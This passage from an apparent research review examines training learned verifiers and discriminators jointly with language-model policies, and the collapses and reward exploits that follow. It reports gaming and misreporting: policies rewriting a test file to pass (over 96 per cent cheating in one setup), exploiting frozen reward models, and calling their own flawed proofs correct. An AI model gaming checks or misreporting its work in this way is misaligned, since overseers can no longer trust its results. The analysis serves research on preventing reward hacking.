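The wrong answers also come from the rewriting model, which starts from the same weights as the policy, rather than from the policy itself, so the reward model never trains directly on the wrong answers it scored too highly. The pairs could still remove some exploits. Suppose a certain closing phrase raises the policy's score. If the phrase appears in a correct answer and the rewriting model keeps it, both answers in the pair contain it, and the reward model learns to ignore it. An exploit that occurs only in wrong answers would never enter a pair.

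### A collapse that updating prevented

Hong and colleagues trained two policies, with 1.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, for ten passes over 10,000 questions. They compared Cooper with a fixed copy of the same reward model and with a reward from Math-Verify alone.

With the fixed reward model, the larger policy's accuracy on MATH-500 began to fall around step 120, dropping from 58 per cent to below 52 per cent while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. With joint updates, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05 per cent. The table gives the final MATH-500 accuracy in per cent.

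| Reward | 1.5-billion policy | 1-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.63 | 29.58 |
| Math-Verify only | 57.55 | 34.20 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.70 | 20.70 |
| Cooper | 58.05 | 34.88 |

The paper's figures for the fixed reward model are inconsistent. The final 29.70 per cent is far lower than the description of the training curve suggests. For the same policy, the paper reports an average of 38.91 over five tests, but the five scores average 29.17. The size of the collapse is uncertain, though it is large in every version of the figures.

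The fixed reward model probably caused the collapse. The policy's training alone was not enough to cause it, since the run rewarded only by Math-Verify improved steadily, and updating the reward model removed the problem for both policies. Updating a verifier during training can therefore make training more stable than keeping it fixed.

Cooper's average advantage over Math-Verify alone is about half a percentage point for each policy, which could be noise. On these questions, a team with an answer key could have skipped the learned reward model and lost little. The comparison is more useful as evidence about stability than as an argument for using Cooper.

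Hong and colleagues also tracked the updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of test solutions. It stayed around 89.7 per cent, varying by less than half a point, which they take as evidence that the updates did not destabilise the model. But the reward model that was kept fixed scored 89.4 per cent on the same kind of test, and the policy still exploited it. The measurement shows that the updates did not damage the reward model's general accuracy, but not whether they made it harder to exploit. To test that, the team would need to train new adversaries against saved versions of the reward model.

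Cooper's run was also too short to show whether updating the reward model prevented a collapse or only postponed it. If the batch size of 512 means 512 questions, training lasted about 195 steps, only about 75 beyond the point where the fixed reward model failed. One of the brevity runs by Lee and colleagues looked healthy at step 400 but had collapsed by step 1,200.

The main results include no repeat runs with different random seeds, though the two policies provide some replication.

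### RL Tango's two sources of reward

Cooper's policy gets its score entirely from the learned reward model. In *RL Tango*, the policy also earns reward directly from the answer key. The policy writes its solution in separate steps, and the verifier judges each step in writing before giving an overall verdict.

The verifier gets a reward of 1 if its overall verdict matches the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. It has no labels for individual steps. The policy gets 1 for a correct final answer, plus $1/K$ for each step the verifier approves and minus $1/K$ for each step it rejects, where $K$ is the number of steps. If the verifier approves four steps out of five, the step rewards add up to 0.6. Dividing by $K$ keeps the policy from getting a higher reward just by writing more steps.

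The algorithm turns each kind of reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better an answer did than others to the same question. It then combines them:

$$A=(1-\alpha)A_{\text{answer}}+\alpha A_{\text{steps}}.$$

With GRPO, *RL Tango* lowers $\alpha$, the weight on the verifier's reward, from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, and cites the risk of reward hacking as a reason. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the verifier with very little influence on the policy by the end. The run is therefore only weak evidence about loops in which a learned verifier supplies most of the reward throughout.

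After 200 policy steps, the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 46.1 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 37.0 per cent for GRPO without the verifier. It reached the final accuracy of the run without the verifier in 60 steps. The longest reported run had 300 policy steps, so *RL Tango*, like Cooper, does not show whether failures appear later in training.

### A verifier that rejected everything

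*RL Tango* reports one collapse, in the verifier. Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, so "incorrect" was usually the right verdict. The verifier quickly learned to give that verdict every time, which earned it a high reward but made its judgements of individual steps useless to the policy.

The fix was to give more weight to the verifier's training examples from the rarer class. Each example's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples in its class. If a batch contains 90 wrong solutions and 10 correct ones, the wrong ones have three times the total weight of the correct ones instead of nine. A running average keeps the weights from jumping between batches.

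The verifiers in *Neural Interactive Proofs* drifted towards rejection for a similar reason. Neither failure seems to require a policy that adapts to the verifier, since a verifier trained on a fixed set of mostly wrong solutions could fail in the same way. Logging the verifier's acceptance rate separately for correct and wrong answers would reveal the problem early, even though overall accuracy might still look good.

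### What happened when one side stayed fixed

*RL Tango* uses a simple task, joining the last letters of a list of words, to test whether the policy and the verifier both need to keep learning. Each step has a known right answer, so the verifier's judgement of it can be checked. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters.

With the policy frozen, the verifier improved at first and then levelled off. With the verifier frozen, the policy made no progress for 20 steps. It improved as $\alpha$ fell and more of the reward came from the answer key, but it finished below a policy trained without any verifier. Both models did best when they were trained together.

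The frozen verifier failed here for a different reason than in Cooper. It had trained for only a few dozen steps, mainly to learn the output format, so its feedback was poor from the start. Cooper's fixed reward model was accurate at first, but the policy learned to exploit it. A frozen-verifier control is hard to interpret unless the paper reports how good the verifier was when frozen. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) also reports that a fixed verifier limited progress, though its loop has no outside labels.

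*RL Tango* includes no run without the 40 steps of verifier training at the start, so it is unclear whether these results required them.

### One set of weights in both roles

When the policy and verifier share weights, training can raise the reward without improving the answers. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes answer $y$, and let $r_\theta(y)$ be the score it gives that answer. The effect of a small change in the weights on the average reward has two parts:

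$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]+\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)].$$

When a language model and its verifier share weights, the gradient of the expected score has two parts. The first makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second raises the scores of answers the model already writes, and it is zero if the verifier is a separate model. Standard policy-gradient methods treat each score as a fixed number, so they use only the first part. But with shared weights, even that update can make the verifier more lenient as a side effect, and nothing in the reward corrects this.

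Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) saw results that fit this explanation in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model at Cohere to follow detailed instructions and to score its own answers against a checklist. When the model had no labelled examples for the verifier role, its accuracy on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent by step 400, while the measured reward improved.

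In the same study, when a frozen copy of the initial policy did the scoring, accuracy was 73.8 per cent after 200 steps, almost exactly where it started. The verifier began with the same ability in both cases, so a weak verifier alone doesn't seem to explain the fall. Sharing the weights is the more likely cause, although the run with the frozen verifier was only half as long.

Dash and colleagues then anchored the verifier role by training it on labelled examples of requirements that answers did or did not meet. They also penalised "yes" votes on answers that failed at least one requirement by the model's own combined votes. With a well-tuned penalty, accuracy reached 75.56 per cent. It rose to 77.02 per cent when they also trained on the model's most confident verdicts on its recent answers and took eight votes per requirement instead of three.

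These stabilised runs lasted only 100 steps, while the collapse was measured at step 400. They show that the model could improve, but not that the additions prevented a later collapse.

### Two ways to earn reward for useless work

*V1* (2026) trains one model both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. Test cases determine which programs are correct, so the labels don't depend on the model's own verdicts. Even so, the paper warns that joint training can collapse in two ways.

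One sign of instability is that the verifier gives every program a middling score. Suppose a verifier scores a program $v$, the truth $y$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and the reward is $1-|v-y|$. A score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. A verifier that can't yet tell good programs from bad also earns 0.5 on average if it guesses 0 or 1, so it gains nothing by guessing. *V1* gives a reward only when the score is within 0.2 of the truth, so a score of 0.5 earns nothing, while a correct guess of 0 or 1 still earns the full reward.

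In the other failure, the model writes empty or obviously wrong programs because they are easy to judge. The verifier role earns a high reward for rejecting them while the programs get worse. To prevent this, *V1* trains the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. This failure depends on the two roles sharing weights, since a separate policy would earn no reward for making its programs easier to judge.

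*V1* describes these collapses but includes no curves of them, so it is unclear how quickly they develop or how often the fixes work. With the fixes, the model's first-attempt accuracy on three programming tests was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher after joint training than after training only to write programs. Training the verifier role on the policy's current programs also worked better than training it on programs the original model had written beforehand. But the runs lasted only 150 steps, and the team selected the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy, which would hide a decline near the end.

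### Forgetting in every run

The most severe failure occurred in a system where one model plays even more roles. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from Cooper's, trained models to hold conversations and use tools, for example to handle customer service requests. Their verifier, called a critic, gives written criticism instead of a number.

The same weights do four jobs, each with its own prompt:

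- **The policy** proposes an action.
- **The critic** predicts what will follow and explains whether the action was a good choice.
- **The refiner** uses the criticism to write a better action, which the policy then learns to produce directly.
- **The target writer** combines what actually happened next with a prediction of the rest, and the critic learns to match the result.

Training directly improves the policy and critic. The refiner and target writer are the same model following instructions, and neither role is trained. As the weights changed, the model became worse at following those instructions in every training run, and the score eventually fell to zero.

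Calculating the critic's targets from a slowly changing copy of the weights did not prevent the failure. The copy moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current weights at each update, so it covers half of any fixed gap in about 138 updates. Because the copy follows the trained model, it will eventually lose the same abilities.

The published test results come from runs that Hong, Liu and colleagues stopped before forgetting became a noticeable problem. Averaged over three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.42 on retail customer service tasks, compared with 0.32 for GRPO.

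In further experiments, they penalised the refiner and target writer for KL divergence from the initial model. This prevented the collapse and allowed longer training. The extra training brought little improvement, so they left the penalties out of the standard method.

The failure looks more like forgetting than a harmful interaction between the policy and the verifier. Once the refiner writes poor actions, the policy learns to imitate them, even if the critic still works. The penalties support this explanation because they act on the two roles that had no training of their own. But all four roles share weights, so the penalties also limit how much the policy and critic can change, and might have reduced a harmful interaction between them.

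A clearer test would train the policy and critic without the penalties while the refiner and target writer use their own frozen copy of the original model. If the run stayed stable, forgetting in the two untrained roles probably caused the collapse. If the score still fell to zero, the interaction between policy and critic would need closer study. Until someone runs this test, the result is a strong reason to be cautious about sharing weights, but weak evidence that co-training itself is unstable.

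### DeepSeek's account of training a proof verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that improved alongside its policy, though the two were updated in alternating stages. The policy learned to write mathematical proofs, which have no short final answer for a program to check. Mathematicians graded a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its grades were to theirs.

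This reward didn't penalise the verifier for inventing flaws, as long as it gave the flawed proof the right grade. The team therefore trained another verifier on experts' ratings to check whether the reported flaws were real. Adding its score to the reward raised the average quality of the first verifier's explanations from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy. But this checking verifier also measured the quality, so some of the rise could be overoptimisation.

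In each round, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first. They then initialized the policy from the verifier's weights and trained it to write proofs. Before the next round, they combined both skills in a single model, and the new verifier started from that model. The verifier that graded the proofs was still a separate model from the policy being trained, so the policy could not directly raise its own reward by becoming a more lenient grader, as a shared model can.

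They had reason to keep the grading separate. When they asked the policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even though the verifier could easily find mistakes. They later rewarded the policy for both good proofs and honest self-assessment, with the proof's grade making up 76 per cent of the combined score.

The source of the labels also changed. As proofs became harder to grade, the verifier first helped human experts by pointing out possible flaws. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and a checking process then confirmed or rejected the flaws it reported. A proof got the lowest grade that enough confirmed analyses supported, or full marks if no analysis found a real flaw. Unclear cases could be discarded.

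The team reports that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements but gives no figures. If the verifier consistently missed a mistake, a flawed proof would get full marks, and the next verifier would learn from that label. The final rounds therefore had a weaker external check than Cooper or *RL Tango*, which used answer keys throughout.

In human-graded tests, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a large amount of computation to search for and check proofs. The loop evidently didn't end in collapse. But Shao and colleagues give no round-by-round scores for the policy or verifier, so readers can't tell whether progress was steady, whether old mistakes returned, or whether the team had to repair a bad round.

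## Training a discriminator against the policy

A discriminator has only expert answers to learn from, with no answer key or human verdicts, and the policy earns reward for answers that pass as an expert's. Of the loops that train a verifier alongside a policy, these most resemble generative adversarial networks, because the discriminator's target shifts with every policy update. One published language model run oscillated and then collapsed when its discriminator trained only on the newest answers. Other teams have trained discriminators that way for longer without reporting a collapse, so the risk seems to depend on the design.

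### Why a plain classifier ends up guessing

The simplest discriminator reads one answer and decides whether an expert or the policy wrote it. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that an expert writes answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the policy does. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of each, its best estimate that an expert wrote $y$ is

$$D^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y)+\pi(y)}.$$

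Once the policy matches the experts, this equals one half for every answer.

Cai and colleagues found this design unstable while developing their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization). Their discriminator, called a critic, is a language model that reasons about an answer before giving a verdict. In the plain version, the policy receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is "expert" and 0 otherwise. When the critic can't distinguish the policy's answers from the expert's, its verdict is random. In a group of 16 equally good answers, about eight receive 1 and eight receive 0, and the policy learns to imitate the ones rewarded by chance. On mathematics questions this can happen early in training, because a correct final answer looks much the same whoever wrote it.

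Part of the noise comes from turning the discriminator's probability into a yes or no. If the probability itself were the reward, all 16 answers would get 0.5. The policy would learn nothing from that group, but it wouldn't be pushed in a random direction. Several of the later methods use the probability as the reward.

### Comparing pairs and allowing ties

RARO's critic instead sees an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question. It names the one it thinks the expert wrote, or calls a tie. The rewards are

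$$R_{\text{critic}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it names the expert's answer,}\\ \tau_c & \text{if it calls a tie,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad R_{\text{policy}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the critic names the policy's answer,}\\ \tau_p & \text{if it calls a tie,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For mathematics, the reward for a tie is $\tau_c=0.55$ for the critic and $\tau_p=0.6$ for the policy. Suppose the expert and the policy both answer 12. The critic would average 0.5 by guessing which answer is the expert's, so its best choice is to call a tie, which gives the policy 0.6. Now suppose the policy answers 15, and the critic correctly picks 12 as the expert's answer 80 per cent of the time. The critic then averages 0.8 and the policy 0.2, so the policy gets 0.4 more on average when its answer is right.

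A critic that can't tell good answers from bad also does best by calling a tie, so a high rate of ties is hard to interpret. In a healthy run on DeepMath, a large set of maths problems, the critic called about 70 per cent of pairs ties after roughly 150 steps, but the final policy answered 41 per cent of the test questions correctly. Unless the training questions were much easier, many of those ties rewarded wrong answers. When Cai and colleagues made the critic give its verdict without reasoning first, it called every pair a tie and the policy stopped learning.

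RARO trains one model as both policy and discriminator at the same time. The table compares its main results, in per cent, with those of supervised training on the expert answers and reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers. For poetry, the number is how often GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to the human one.

| Task and model size | Supervised training | RARO | Answer checker |
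|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (make 24 from four numbers), 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

### What happened without the replay buffer

RARO takes half of the critic's training pairs from the current batch and half from a replay buffer, which stores all the policy's past answers. Cai and colleagues tested the buffer by removing it from a 1.5-billion-parameter run on DeepMath. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to swing severely. The critic eventually defaulted to calling ties, and progress stopped. The best checkpoint from that run scored 35.4 per cent, while the run with the buffer reached 41.3 per cent and supervised training reached 35.7 per cent.

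The case for the buffer therefore rests on an observed failure in a language model, not only on an analogy with image models. The cause of that failure is less certain. Cai and colleagues say that the policy cycled through a fixed set of strategies that the critic had forgotten how to detect, but their evidence is the critic's reward curve. They don't identify the strategies or show that an old one worked again. The curve would also swing if the policy kept finding new exploits and the critic kept catching up.

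The buffer's success favours the forgetting explanation, since old answers mainly help the critic against things the policy has done before. But the buffer also halves the share of new answers in the critic's training, which may reduce the swings by making the critic react more slowly. A cross-play grid could distinguish the two explanations with little extra work.

A third possible explanation is that the policy and critic share weights. Training the policy also changes the critic, so the critic might lose its skill even if the policy never returned to an old exploit. With the buffer in place, using separate models lowered accuracy slightly, to 39.4 per cent. Cai and colleagues didn't try separate models without the buffer, which would show whether sharing weights was part of the problem. The result also seems to come from a single training run, because the paper's error estimates come from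 resampling test questions rather than repeating the training.

Even with the buffer, both roles' rewards oscillated in the 7-billion-parameter poetry run, and so did the validation score, although it rose overall. One possible reason is that the poetry runs set $\tau_c$ to 0.5. A critic that can't decide between two poems then earns no more from a tie than from a guess, so random guessing returns. Cai and colleagues suggest other causes, including overfitting to temporary quirks in the policy's answers and real disagreement over what makes a good poem.

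On Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with RARO improved and then got worse. The critic didn't cause the decline, since the same thing happened when a program checked the answers instead. Cai and colleagues suspect the cause was a mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that computes updates.

### A discriminator combined with a flawed test

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a discriminator to supplement a verifier rather than replace it. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), multiplies two scores:

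$$R(y)=v(y)\,D(y),$$

where $v(y)$ is 1 if the answer passes the automatic check and 0 if it fails, and $D(y)$ is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. An answer that fails the check earns nothing, however human it looks.

One task has a deliberately flawed check. The policy must solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file and return a second file, which contains the test, unchanged. The training reward runs the solution against the returned test, so the policy can earn the reward by rewriting the test. True accuracy is measured with the original test. The 3-billion-parameter policy first learned from demonstrations, 10 per cent of which included this kind of cheating.

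Ordinary reinforcement learning on the flawed reward led to a cheating rate above 96 per cent at each of three strengths of KL penalty, including zero. VARL raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent and ended with a cheating rate of 1 per cent. A policy trained on the discriminator's score alone cheated little but barely improved, so VARL's result depended on both parts of the reward.

Cheating rose briefly under VARL, at around step 30, and then fell back. The formula for $D^*$ shows how this could happen. Suppose the discriminator can only distinguish cheating from honest work, and that cheating occurs in 10 per cent of the demonstrations but 90 per cent of the policy's passing answers. A cheating answer then gets $0.1/(0.1+0.9)=0.1$, while an honest one gets $0.9/(0.9+0.1)=0.9$. The score for cheating falls as the policy cheats more often. If only 10 per cent of the policy's passing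 answers involved cheating, as in the demonstrations, both kinds would get 0.5. The final cheating rate was below 10 per cent, perhaps because the discriminator continued to train on cheating answers from the earlier spike.

This correction depends on multiplying the scores. When Damani and colleagues added them instead, a cheating answer still earned a full point for passing the test, and results on this task were much worse. On bug fixing, where the two scores rarely conflict, adding and multiplying worked about equally well. VARL raised bug-fixing accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping its edits about as small as human ones. In story writing, it raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent.

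### Precautions without a test

VARL includes three precautions against instability. The discriminator trains for 20 steps before the policy starts to learn. After that, the discriminator updates only when its accuracy on the latest answers is below 80 per cent, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy. Half of its policy examples come from a buffer of recent passing answers and half from a second buffer, which holds a roughly even sample of all passing answers so far.

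Damani and colleagues justify the buffers by calling cycling and forgetting "common failure modes in adversarial optimization". Their reported comparisons vary the reward and the discriminator's input, but not the buffers, the warm-up or the accuracy threshold, so forgetting in VARL remains an assumption. The runs might also have been too short to reveal it. With 128 prompts per step and one pass over the data, training lasted about 117 steps on the arithmetic task and about 195 on story writing, while RARO trained without a buffer ran into trouble after about 300.

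VARL's clearest oscillation had a different source, the discriminator's reliance on length. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length to tell human work from the policy's, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. In the main version, another language model first reduced each story to a short description of its plot, style and tone, and training was steadier and the reward higher. Both versions apparently used the buffers, so keeping old answers in buffers was not enough to prevent the swings when the discriminator could rely on length. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

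Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use a buffer. It holds the 50 latest batches and is intended to broaden the discriminator's training data and make its target change less. They add a 250-step warm-up and update the discriminator three times for each policy update. Their ablations don't test any of these choices. They did test limits on the size of the reward. Accuracy stayed between 52 and 58 per cent with no clear pattern, and the version without a limit was among the best.

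Their discriminator scores written reasoning. Its good examples include policy solutions that reach the expert's final answer, and its bad examples include solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with errors deliberately inserted. Labelling solutions by more than who wrote them keeps the discriminator from relying on writing style, the kind of shortcut that OpenAI's group suspected in its verifiers. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics problems, using agreement with the expert's answer raised accuracy from 31 to 56 per cent. Checking for agreement is much like using an answer key, so the discriminator's target changes less than RARO's does.

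Even with every precaution, the results depended on how often the discriminator gave a score. On the same kind of problems, a 7-billion-parameter policy reached 85.8 per cent accuracy when the discriminator scored only the end of each solution, compared with 70.1 per cent for supervised training. When it scored every token, accuracy was 38.4 per cent. Fanconi and colleagues think that scoring every token amplifies the discriminator's mistakes. They also saw overoptimisation even though the discriminator was updated throughout training: the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy. The method beat supervised training in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset when the best of three scoring frequencies was chosen for each.

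### Fixed and co-trained discriminators

The most direct comparison of fixed and co-trained discriminators comes from distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained students on about 200,000 responses from GPT-5-Chat. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's response above the student's, and the student's reward is the discriminator's score for its response.

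For the fixed version, they trained a student on the teacher's responses, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its output for two passes through the data. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. Response length did not run away like this in the co-trained version. The full schedule was about 2,400 steps. A third of these were warm-up, and the two models trained against each other for the other 1,600 or so. There was no replay buffer.

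This is good evidence that updating the discriminator prevents a failure that a fixed one allows, but weaker evidence that the loop became stable. On the main test, responses from the Qwen students were within about 5 per cent of the teacher's length before training and 26 to 33 per cent longer than the teacher's after co-training. Ye and colleagues also chose checkpoints partly by whether the response length was acceptable, so the published scores may leave out worse periods of training.

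Ye and colleagues also tested the method without each warm-up. GPT-4o scored the 7-billion-parameter student at 50.8 with the full method, 49.7 when the student skipped its warm-up, and 49.0 when the discriminator did. With supervised training alone, the student scored 49.2. Ye and colleagues explain that an unprepared discriminator gives too little useful feedback, while an unprepared student is too easy to tell from the teacher. They don't report oscillation or collapse in either case.

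*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) also reports better results from joint training than from a fixed discriminator, and credits joint training with limiting drift and overfitting to a static reward.

### Replaying old answers at equal cost

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tested replay in the same kind of distillation. They replaced half of each discriminator batch with recent comparisons between teacher and student, while the student still learned only from new responses. They kept the batch size and number of discriminator updates the same, so extra training can't explain the difference.

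Replay raised average results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points across two student families and three judges. It also steadied the discriminator's accuracy on new responses, which fell below chance six times without replay and once with it. When accuracy is below chance, the discriminator scores the student's responses higher than the teacher's more often than not.

Those dips are a sign that the student had found responses the discriminator overrated, but they don't show that it had used the same responses before. Ma and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a student that moves from false answers to unhelpful refusals and might later return to false answers. Their pool keeps only recent comparisons, so it can't protect against an exploit that comes back after a long absence.

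Their theory suggests another way replay could help. With unlimited data, the best discriminator score for a response is

$$r^*(y)=\log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)}+\text{constant},$$

where $\tau(y)$ is the teacher's probability of writing $y$ and $q(y)$ is its probability among the student responses used to train the discriminator. Suppose the teacher writes type A 80 per cent of the time and type B 20 per cent, while the current student does the reverse. The gap between the two scores is $\log 16\approx 2.77$. If half of the student responses come from a pool split evenly between A and B, the gap falls to about 2.01. The discriminator reacts less strongly to the latest student, even if it never forgot anything.

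GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, so a smaller gap alone would change little here. Replay must also have changed the ranking or relative spacing of the student's responses. Comparing a recent pool with an equally large sample from the whole run would help show whether keeping older samples matters.

The runs without replay also did much better than RARO's. They lost a point or two and performed badly at times, but did not collapse.

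### Long runs without a buffer

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a discriminator doesn't always need a replay buffer. Its judge is a separate model that reads one answer at a time, and the policy's only reward is the judge's probability that the answer came from the reference set. This is the plain classifier that RARO abandoned, except that it outputs a probability instead of a sampled verdict.

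They tested it on multiplying four-digit numbers, on the arithmetic puzzle with the editable test, and on working out chemical formulas. With capable judges and enough training, it matched reinforcement learning with exact rewards. After 4,000 steps on the arithmetic puzzle, more than ten times as long as RARO took to start oscillating, a policy with a 32-billion-parameter judge overtook both comparison runs that used exact rewards. Bou and colleagues used replay only in their final experiment, on abstracts for medical research grants.

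Several differences from RARO could explain the result. The judge has its own weights, and it skips updates when its recent accuracy is too high. The answers are short, which leaves little room for stylistic tricks. Bou and colleagues also report each run's best accuracy on held-out questions, which would not reveal a later decline. Still, the result suggests that a discriminator trained only on new answers does not always collapse quickly.

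The evidence also conflicts on judge size. Bou and colleagues got better results from larger judges, while Ye and colleagues found that a discriminator larger than the student gave no improvement. The tasks may explain the difference, since a judge has to do some arithmetic to spot a wrong multiplication result, while even a small judge can recognise a chatbot's style.

### Reading the discriminator's accuracy

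Discriminator accuracy near 50 per cent could mean that the policy has matched the experts or that the discriminator has failed. Fanconi and colleagues treat it as a good sign only if the policy's accuracy on held-out questions is also rising.

Changes in the discriminator's accuracy are ambiguous too. *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the drop after each policy update as evidence that the policy has not lost variety, since repetitive output should be easy to detect. But a policy that jumps from one narrow kind of output to another would cause the same drops. The generator in the small GAN that Metz and colleagues trained on eight clusters jumped in this way. The 2026 paper's other measurements, a gradual fall in entropy and a steady spread of rewards, are better evidence that its runs were healthy.

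The spread of rewards across the student's responses to a prompt needs its own plot because nothing in the discriminator's training maintains it. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) examined the method that Ye and colleagues introduced and found that, throughout training, the student's responses received nearly identical scores on about 8.5 per cent of prompts, or about 15 per cent under a looser threshold. The discriminator's loss is convex in the student's scores, so for a given average score it is lowest when all the scores are equal. A discriminator can therefore get better at separating student from teacher while its scores give less information about which of the student's responses is best.

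The final table sets out what each stabiliser is for and whether anyone has shown the failure it targets.

| Stabiliser | Failure it targets | Shown or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the discriminator during the run | Exploitation of a fixed discriminator | Shown by Ye and colleagues |
| Replay buffer | Forgetting old exploits | Oscillation and collapse shown by Cai and colleagues, and below-chance dips by Ma and colleagues; the return of old exploits is inferred. Assumed by Damani and colleagues and Fanconi and colleagues |
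| Comparing pairs of answers | Noisy verdicts on single answers | Shown by Cai and colleagues |
| Allowing ties | Forced guesses between equal answers | Lower accuracy shown by Cai and colleagues; the cause is inferred |
| Reasoning before the verdict | A critic that always calls a tie | Shown by Cai and colleagues |
| Warm-up | One model starting far ahead of the other | Lower scores shown by Ye and colleagues; instability assumed |
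| Updating only when accuracy is low | A discriminator too strong to teach the policy | Assumed by Damani and colleagues |
| Several discriminator updates per policy update | A discriminator that lags behind | Assumed by Fanconi and colleagues |
| Limiting the size of rewards | Unstable updates from extreme scores | Tested by Fanconi and colleagues, with no clear benefit |
| Showing the discriminator summaries | Reliance on length and other shortcuts | Swings in length shown by Damani and colleagues |
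| Labelling by agreement with expert answers | Judging style instead of reasoning | Shown by Fanconi and colleagues |

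## When the model being trained also supplies the verdicts

When a model grades its own answers, every training update also changes how it grades. Dash and colleagues' self-scoring model earned a higher reward while its instruction-following got worse. Other methods rely even more heavily on the model's own verdicts, either by asking it to score its answers or by holding a vote among them. In the published failures, quality falls and does not recover, and none shows oscillation.

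### Self-judging over several rounds

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to judge its own answers. The first round was ordinary training on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. Only the second and third rounds used the model's own verdicts. In these rounds, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times from 0 to 5. It then trained on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely without a separate reward model.

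GPT-4 compared the results with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Judging accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranked the same way people did.

| Round | Win rate (per cent) | Judging accuracy (per cent) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.94 | 78.7 | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.38 | 80.4 | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.44 | 81.7 | 2,552 |

The model seemed to get better at both answering and judging, but its answers also more than doubled in length, and automatic judges tend to favour long answers. The paper's authors compared answers blind on 50 prompts, and their results agreed with GPT-4's verdicts. Scores fell in both self-judged rounds on four of the five fixed-answer benchmarks in the main results, including school mathematics, which went from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent. Yuan and colleagues regard these scores as roughly unchanged and note that the training prompts had little to do with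 such tasks. The test of the model's judging used a fixed set of other answers that people had ranked, so it doesn't show how well the model judged its own longer answers.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, went a round further. Their method, DICE, calculates the reward from the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)},$$

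where $\pi_t$ is the latest policy and $\pi_{t-1}$ the version before it. An answer scores highly if the last round of training made it more likely, so each round tends to push the policy further in the direction it last moved. To limit the damage, DICE penalises length and mixes in some of the original human preferences. The comparison method simply prompts the model for a score out of five.

The table gives win rates after a correction for answer length, in per cent.

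| Starting model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion), prompted scores | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion), DICE | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Zephyr (7 billion), prompted scores | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Zephyr (7 billion), DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |

The test has 805 prompts, so each number has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Three of the four falls in round three are between 4.9 and 7 points, too large to dismiss as noise. The falls are consistent with the earlier success because they came one round after Yuan's team had stopped. Both starting models had already been through one round of DPO, so Chen and colleagues treat their second round as equivalent to the third and last round of *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

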